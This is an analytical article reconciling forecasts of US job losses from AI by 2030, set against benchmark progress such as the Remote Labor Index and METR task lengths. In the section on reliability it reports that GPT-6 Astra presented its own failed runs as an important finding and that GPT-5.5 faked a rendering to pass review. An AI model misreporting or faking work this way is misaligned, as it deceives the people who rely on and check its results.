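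This method doesn't require a guess about how many employers will turn saved labor into job cuts, because the ratio already reflects past employers' decisions. But it assumes that today's employers will behave like past ones, and that a ratio measured on small productivity gains still holds for a 15% gain.

Goldman's estimate has risen since August 2025, when Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put it at 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under different assumptions. The productivity assumption was also 15% then, but the method has since changed. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that the older estimate measured the stock of unemployed people, while the newer one measures the flow of people out of jobs. Someone who loses a job and finds another within a month hardly affects the first measure but counts fully in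 the second. The increase is therefore not evidence that AI became more of a threat to jobs in that year.

Goldman's and Forrester's figures are comparable only if they cover the same technology and period. The table assumes that the displacement Goldman forecasts happens at an even pace.

| | Goldman Sachs | Forrester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 15 million | 10.4 million |
| Generative AI only | 15 million | 5.17 million |
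| Generative AI only, over five years | 7.5 million | 5.17 million |

Goldman's figure is about 45% higher than Forrester's in both the first and last rows. The gap is about the same by coincidence, because removing robots and office software halves Forrester's figure and shortening the period halves Goldman's.

A modest change in timing would close the remaining gap of 2.3 million jobs. If each 1% gain in productivity displaces 0.6% of workers, Forrester's loss of 3.0% of jobs to generative AI corresponds to a productivity gain of 5%. The two forecasts therefore agree if a third of Goldman's 15% gain arrives by 2030. That is plausible, since 赵 reports that only 23% of US establishments had made AI part of any regular workflow by October, and Goldman thinks most of the gain is still to come.

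The gap could widen again because Forrester and Goldman define job losses differently. Forrester counts a job as lost if the employer stops filling it, and some of Goldman's 3% from slower hiring must be such jobs. Including the full 3% would raise Goldman's five-year figure to about 10 million, nearly twice Forrester's. That is too high, because slower hiring also includes positions that never existed.

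Goldman's split between departures and hiring is also somewhat doubtful. Goldman studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including photo processors, typists and bank tellers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in five years. The rate at which workers left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. The payroll data on young workers show the opposite pattern for AI so far, with less hiring and no increase in departures. Departures may rise later, or AI may be affecting jobs differently from the technologies on which Goldman based its split.

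### How much automated work turns into job cuts?

Gartner's figure of 8.9 million covers the whole world, while Forrester's similar figure of 10.4 million covers only the US. DIGIT and *Gartner says AI will create more jobs than it destroys* (Martins, 2026) both make Gartner's global scope clear. Tilo gives Gartner's totals without a region in the US edition of a human resources magazine, so readers could easily mistake them for US figures.

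Gartner expects just over 20% of workers, or 435.5 million people, to have to adapt to changes in their jobs by 2030. This implies a workforce of a little under 2.2 billion, so the 8.9 million jobs Gartner expects to be lost are 0.4% of the total. If US jobs disappeared at that rate, the country would lose about 700,000, compared with the 5.17 million that Forrester attributes to generative AI. Gartner expects the technology industry to lose the largest share of its jobs, 1.8%. Even if AI eliminated jobs at that rate across the US, the loss would be 3.1 million.

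For both forecasts to be right, 58% of the job losses in Gartner's global forecast would have to be in the US, which has about 8% of the workers the forecast covers. That is implausible, even though American companies may well adopt AI sooner than most and the US has a lot of office work. Gartner counts only losses "directly attributable to AI", which may be a stricter test than Forrester's, but this could hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

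Forrester and Gartner both expect AI to change about 20% of jobs, but they disagree about how many it will eliminate. Forrester expects generative AI to influence 6.6 jobs for every one it eliminates, while Gartner expects AI to change 49 for every one it eliminates. Neither firm has published enough to show why its ratio is better.

McKinsey's figures show how much a forecast depends on the way it converts automated work into job losses. McKinsey says existing technologies could in theory automate activities that take up 57% of US work hours, but stresses that this is not a forecast of job losses. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports that automation could absorb half of work hours by 2035. But Ramírez and colleagues expect it to reduce demand for labor by the equivalent of only 36 million full-time jobs, or roughly 23% of employment. On these numbers, less than half of the automated work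 reduces labor demand, and part of that reduction is hours saved in jobs that survive.

Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who appeared on the same podcast as Acemoglu, argues that AI's capabilities are a poor guide to job losses. An AI system may be able to answer a medical question, but it also needs access to private records, and making it reliable enough may cost more than it saves. He therefore expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and people to keep doing many minor tasks for a long time.

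Thompson also thinks it matters which tasks a machine takes over. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Many more people could do the job, so wages fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders doing harder work for better pay. A forecaster who counts only the share of tasks that AI can do would miss this difference.

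### New jobs and new occupations

McKinsey's 11 million is even closer to Forrester's 10.4 million, and both firms include AI and other automation. But McKinsey counts workers who have to leave a shrinking occupation, after allowing for new demand within it. Suppose there are 100,000 clerks, automation takes over the work of 30,000, and growing businesses need 20,000 more. The occupation shrinks by 10,000, so about 10,000 clerks have to find a different occupation. Forrester could count up to 30,000 lost jobs.

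McKinsey's 36 million is closer to a gross figure. Half of it, for the five years to 2030, is 18 million, or 1.7 times Forrester's total. But McKinsey measures labor in full-time equivalents, so saving eight people an hour a day each counts as one job even if all eight keep theirs. Forrester would call those jobs influenced. Removing the hours saved in jobs that people keep would bring McKinsey's figure closer to Forrester's, perhaps below it. The published totals aren't detailed enough to do this, so McKinsey's figure in Forrester's terms can only be given as at most about 18 million.

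McKinsey expects growth to create demand for more than 40 million jobs over the decade, more than automation will remove. It expects this demand to come from an aging population, rising living standards, building infrastructure, AI companies, and occupations that don't exist yet. Like the government, McKinsey expects the US to have more jobs in 2035, but it also expects fewer workers to fill them. A shortage of workers would help displaced clerks only if they could do the available jobs.

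Moving workers into new occupations could be difficult. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, calculates that 770,000 people a year would have to move to a different occupational group, 3.6 times the historical rate. An administrative assistant already does much of what a project manager does, but many employers ask project managers for a degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about a fifth of the skills a home health aide needs. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining.

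Briggs is confident about job creation in the long run. By his figures, the US creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Creating 5% more would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years, which equals the number of workers he expects AI to displace. PYMNTS mentions this job creation in its article, but not in its headline that AI will "eliminate" 15 million jobs.

Acemoglu objects that no economic law makes job creation keep up with job destruction. He argues that job creation kept up in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, and that men without college degrees have suffered most. He still expects only limited net losses in the next five years, because employers lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models. He expects larger losses within 10 to 15 years if investment continues to favor replacing workers over helping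 them.

Acemoglu's ceiling of 2% of US jobs, or 3.4 million, is a net figure, so it can't be compared directly with Forrester's gross one. If AI also led employers to create at least 1.8 million jobs, Forrester's 5.17 million losses to generative AI would amount to a net loss within that ceiling, so the two forecasts needn't conflict. Forrester's number is harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's view of which jobs are vulnerable. He names customer service and back-office work, which he thinks employ eight or nine million Americans in total. If all the losses were in those fields, around 60% of their jobs would disappear in five years. Forrester must therefore expect AI to eliminate many jobs elsewhere, as its emphasis on software developers suggests.

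Gartner's forecast of a net gain depends on job creation speeding up. It estimates 2.2 million jobs lost to AI and 1.6 million gained in 2026, a net loss of 600,000. If its totals for 2030 start with 2026, losses would have to slow to about 1.7 million a year while gains rose to about 2.3 million. It seems odd to expect annual losses to fall as AI improves and more companies adopt it, and the reason isn't clear from Gartner's public figures.

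It also leaves "deferred" jobs out of the losses, as Forrester's definition does. These are positions that executives put off creating, 1.3 million of them in 2026.

The technology industry accounts for 89% of Gartner's net gain, according to Martins, but only 1.9 million of the 10.6 million jobs created, or 18%. Its share of the net gain is much larger because job gains and losses nearly cancel out in the rest of the economy.

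### Recessions and unemployment

Amodei's warning can't be converted into a number of lost jobs. "Entry-level white-collar" has no official definition, and he might have meant that existing jobs would end, that employers would stop hiring beginners, or both. His prediction that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% is easier to quantify. The US labor force is about 170 million people, of whom 4.0%, or 6.8 million, are unemployed. At 10% to 20%, 17 million to 34 million people would be unemployed, an increase of about 10 million to 27 million.

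The lower figure is close to Forrester's 10.4 million, but it implies much higher unemployment. Amodei's 10 million extra unemployed would all be out of work at the same time. Forrester's losses would add that many only if almost nobody who lost a job over the five years had found another by the end.

Briggs, at Goldman, expects 15 million displaced workers to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point at its peak if the losses are spread over ten years and most people find work within a year. If 1.5 million people lost their jobs each year and each stayed out of work for a full year, the rate would be about 0.9 points higher. If half of the 15 million instead lost their jobs in one year, the rate could rise by 4.4 points, to about 8.4%. That is still below Amodei's range, but it doesn't include people who would lose their jobs in a recession anyway.

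Briggs takes such bunching seriously because employers have tended to automate in downturns. In the 25 occupations Goldman studied, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. A recession could therefore speed up automation, and AI could make the recession worse. Forrester's total for 2030 may depend a lot on whether there is a recession before then, but Forrester has published no assumption about one.

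In June, Briggs estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, or 120,000 to 180,000 a year. That is far below the roughly one million jobs a year that generative AI would eliminate under Forrester's forecast if the losses were spread evenly. His figure measures net job growth in only a few industries, such as technology, management consulting and graphic design, so it may miss some losses. Even so, like the data on young workers, it is more consistent with losses that come late in the forecast period than with steady losses.

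### What the forecasters sell

Gartner and McKinsey, like Forrester, advise companies on new technology, so all three have a commercial interest in forecasting that AI will change many more jobs than it eliminates. McKinsey thinks more than 70% of workers could need some degree of "reinvention", which it defines loosely to include anyone who spends more than 15% of their time on new tasks. But the academics Acemoglu and Thompson also doubt that mass job losses are near, so the advisers' view doesn't depend on their commercial interest.

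Goldman's clients are investors, who want to know whether AI will earn enough to justify its cost. According to 赵, the bank estimates that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits that share prices already seem to reflect. Savings on labor could pay for part of that. Goldman therefore has a reason to study displacement closely, but no clear incentive to estimate high or low, since a bank can lose clients by being wrong in either direction.

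Exposure figures are the easiest to publicize because they are so large. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* estimates that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation by AI, more than thirty times the number Gartner expects to disappear by 2030. Both figures could be right, since exposed jobs won't necessarily disappear.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his warning that AI could do half of junior office work also advertises his product. But the warning invites regulation and public hostility, which most companies would rather avoid. He also sees new models before outside forecasters do. That is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do, but it gives him much less insight into how soon an insurance company will reorganize its claims department.

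## Would faster AI progress make the forecast too low?

Faster AI progress has made it more likely that Forrester's forecast is too low, at least for the half of the losses it attributes to generative AI. Two months before the forecast came out, the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. By November 2026, the best could complete 41.3%. But job losses also depend on how much employers change, and they have changed far less than AI has.

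### What Forrester assumed about AI

Gownder thought the AI of late 2025 was too unreliable to replace many people. "A lot of generative AI stuff isn't really working," he told The Register, as Landymore reports. The article that Visionary Marketing published with his interview describes hallucinations, false statements that an AI model presents as fact, as a persistent problem that workers have to catch and correct. It gives the example of the consulting firm Deloitte, which had to give the Australian government a refund for a report with invented academic citations and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

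Forrester (2025) was similarly gloomy in its technology predictions for 2026. It expected companies to postpone a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027, because fewer than a third of decision-makers could connect AI to their company's financial growth. Gownder's phrase "more agent-ish" fits this view of agents as able to do parts of a job but still needing a lot of help.

He does expect AI to improve. He writes on the Forrester blog that it will take over "increasing numbers of workflows and tasks", while work remains "largely human" for the next five years. Progress in 2026 very probably beat his and O'Grady's expectations, though outsiders can't be certain because those expectations are unpublished. They thought that much of generative AI didn't work, so they are unlikely to have expected a 16-fold improvement in about a year on a test of real projects.

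### Hinton and the radiologists

Gownder cites the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to show how badly predictions about AI and jobs can fail. In 2016 Hinton said "we should stop training radiologists now", because he thought deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has since grown by 55%.

Hinton combined a claim about technology with a claim about jobs. Even if deep learning had read every scan better than a doctor by 2021, hospitals would still have needed people to discuss the results with surgeons, do biopsies and take responsibility for the diagnosis. They might also have ordered more scans. The example is good evidence that AI can master the central task of a job without eliminating the job.

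The radiology example is much weaker evidence about today's systems. The software of 2016 recognized patterns in images but couldn't write a report, answer a follow-up question or operate the hospital's other programs. Current agents can attempt all three, which leaves less of the job for a person. Radiology is also only one occupation, and examples of the opposite are just as easy to find, such as the typists, photo processors and other workers in Goldman's study whom technology displaced.

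Pessimistic claims about AI have become outdated too. In January 2026, Landymore cited the Remote Labor Index as evidence that AI wasn't ready, because no agent had completed more than 3% of its projects. That was a fair description of the test at the time, but it was out of date within months.

### How much paid work can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from work that freelancers had already done. The researchers collected 550 projects, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork, and kept 240, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost $200 or less.

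In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent gets a client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with a freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer.

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed |
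| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the middle score, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest. Anthropic's newest model scored well above the others. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% of projects, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI advertises for "the most demanding professional work" (*GPT-6 Astra*), completed 20.8%.

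A smaller improvement at each step of the work can produce a jump this large, so an agent can go quite suddenly from failing almost all projects to completing most of them. Suppose every project has ten steps and one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects, because 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025. At 91.5% per step, it completes 41%. At 98%, it would complete 82%.

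Some of the improvement up to mid-2026 came from a better test setup. The researchers first let agents spend $30 per project, then raised the limit to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. Employers can make the same changes, so these gains are as useful to them as gains from a better model.

The score still isn't a share of jobs that AI can do, as Hinchcliffe (2026) also points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The test leaves out physical work, anything that needs contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, so it can't measure progress in customer service, one of the fields Forrester is most worried about. It also uses Upwork's categories of work instead of O\*NET's, so the scores don't fit directly into a model like Forrester's.

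AI does much better when someone has already separated a task from the rest of the job. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to Futurism, GPT-4o, released in 2024, did at least as well as the professional 13.7% of the time, and an advanced version of GPT-5 did so just over 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December 2025, the month Forrester's report came out, but it completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Gownder's distinction between tasks and jobs was sound at that point.

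METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by estimating the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held for five years, an agent that started with one-hour tasks would reach tasks of about 380 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. The pace may have increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

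Progress on longer software tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to other work, however. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on the projects that took people longest. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but was still too hard for the models of mid-2026, even though they could finish digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its own staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye found that the best two models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. That was not enough for Epoch to use any of the work without revision. Hong tested the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at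 real work?* (2026), and they also fell short of the employee standard.

Epoch removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. The group now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Gownder expects this kind of change, in which AI takes over a task without eliminating the job. How long he remains right depends on how many more tasks AI takes over.

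### How many companies and workers use AI?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These are shares of businesses, not of workers.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Employees who use AI only a few times a year aren't close to losing their jobs to it. But a survey of employees can miss jobs that AI has taken over completely, because a system that answers every call by itself has no employee using it.

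People have taken up AI much faster than companies have reorganized around it. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, but an insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to customer records, test it, and decide who handles the cases it gets wrong.

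AI's effects on the economy were still patchy in the spring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May. Fable 5.2 came out six months later, in November, but companies could hardly have reorganized around it yet.

### What can hold job losses back?

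Reliability is still an obstacle, though the errors have changed since Gownder's interview. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a business professor who used Fable 5.2 before its release, writes that its weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Mistakes of judgment can be harder to catch. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

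Employers save less labor if somebody has to check everything AI produces, and AI isn't yet a good replacement for that person. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural rendering with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

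Liability also keeps people in the process. Deloitte was accountable for its report regardless of what software had written it, so a firm in that position has good reason to pay someone to check the citations. There is little evidence on how many jobs licensing rules protect. The rules also protect some workers better than others, since one accountant can sign work that ten juniors used to prepare.

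Gownder estimates that reorganizing takes 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a company that started building a system around Fable 5.2 in November 2026 would have it working between May and November 2028. The delay should be shorter for later models, because switching to a better model is much easier once a company has connected one to its records and procedures, and AI can now write much of the connecting software. Companies can also cut jobs before they have worked out who will do what. The rehiring that Gartner (2026) predicts depends on employers failing to overhaul their workforce planning.

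Cost also limits the best models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of nine standard tests. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour, so at that price the model wouldn't save money on a one-hour task.

Failed attempts cost money too. If an agent spends $150 on each project and clients accept 15.8% of them, each accepted project costs $949, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. At a 41.3% acceptance rate, the cost falls to $363. These are upper estimates for Fable 5, because many runs stay below the $150 limit. The limit for Fable 5.2 may be different. Useful work costs less as agents improve, even when prices stay the same, and Anthropic also cut its price per token (a short piece of text) by 20% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

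Demand can protect jobs even when AI is cheap and reliable, because customers may buy more as prices fall. Software releases, for example, have risen along with AI coding. But this protection weakens as AI does more of the work. If AI does a share *s* of the work, output has to grow to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its original level to keep the same number of people busy.

| Share of the work AI does | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
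| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

If legal advice got cheaper, customers could easily want 11% more of it, but it's hard to imagine them wanting ten times as much. Past cases in which rising demand preserved jobs, such as radiology, mostly involved technology that did a modest part of the work, so they are a poor guide to the cases near the bottom of the table.

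### What if AI overtakes human experts by 2028?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to reach the bottom of that table soon in most computer work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

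The group's big change came in November, with its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

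If they are right, Forrester's assumptions about AI's abilities will be badly out of date with three years of the forecast still to run. White-collar workers hold roughly 60% of US jobs, according to Visionary Marketing, or about 100 million. Forrester expects generative AI to eliminate 5.17 million jobs, which equals about 5% of that total. Losses would reach that number if a quarter of employers each cut a fifth of their white-collar jobs. If half of employers cut two-fifths, the loss would be 20 million.

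Better AI could also increase job losses to robots, which make up the other half of Forrester's total. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of robot control, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But employers still have to buy and install the robots, and conditions on a building site are much less orderly than in a simulation.

People who expect AI to spread slowly can fully agree with the AI Futures Project about AI research and still doubt that millions of jobs will disappear by 2030. An AI company is about the easiest place to automate. Its experiments produce numbers a computer can check, its staff understand the technology, and it doesn't need a customer's or regulator's permission to change how it works. A hospital or an insurer has none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations and laws to take decades to adapt, as they did with electricity.

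Over the past year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose 16-fold while the layoff rate stayed near a record low. So far, this supports the view that better AI does not quickly lead to job losses. But working systems take a long time to build, so one year is too short to tell whether job losses will come slowly or are only delayed. More capable AI could also do much of the work of reorganizing companies. New companies that start with AI have no old departments to reorganize, and established companies might have to follow them or lose customers.

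How much this matters for 2030 depends on how fast job losses grow. The table starts with 150,000 jobs lost to generative AI in 2026, which is the middle of Briggs's estimate of AI's effect on job growth and may be too low.

| Growth in losses each year | Jobs lost to generative AI, 2026–2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 million |
| 100% | 4.7 million |
| 200% | 18.2 million |

To reach Forrester's 5.17 million, losses would have to slightly more than double each year. If AI spreads slowly, losses will probably be close to those in the first row, and the forecast will be too high. The AI Futures Project's forecasts make the last row conceivable, but two-thirds of those losses, or 12 million jobs, would come in 2030 alone. Even with superhuman AI, employers would have to move extraordinarily fast to cut that many.

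### Has Forrester changed its forecast?

Neither Forrester nor Gownder appears to have publicly revised the 10.4 million, or the assumptions behind it, since January 2026. Forrester's AI predictions for 2027 cover spending, governance, the economics of AI models, platform architecture and "enterprise context", according to IBM's *Predictions 2027* (2026), a page offering the report to IBM's customers. The page mentions no jobs forecast. This is only weak evidence that the forecast is unchanged, because a new number would more likely appear in Forrester's research on the future of work, some of which only clients can read.

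Forrester seems to take AI more seriously now. In October 2025 it predicted that the hype would fade. A year later, Forrester (2026) predicted that AI agents would influence 75% of business purchase decisions, and IBM's summary of the AI predictions describes disruption as "moving from anticipation to business reality". But agents could influence that many purchases without replacing the people who make them.

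Forrester roughly doubled its forecast of jobs lost to generative AI partly because of more accurate agents. Agents have improved far more since then, so by the same reasoning its next forecast should be higher. Generative AI accounts for about half of the current total. If Forrester doubled that half once more and left the rest alone, the total would be about 15.5 million, or 9.1% of jobs.
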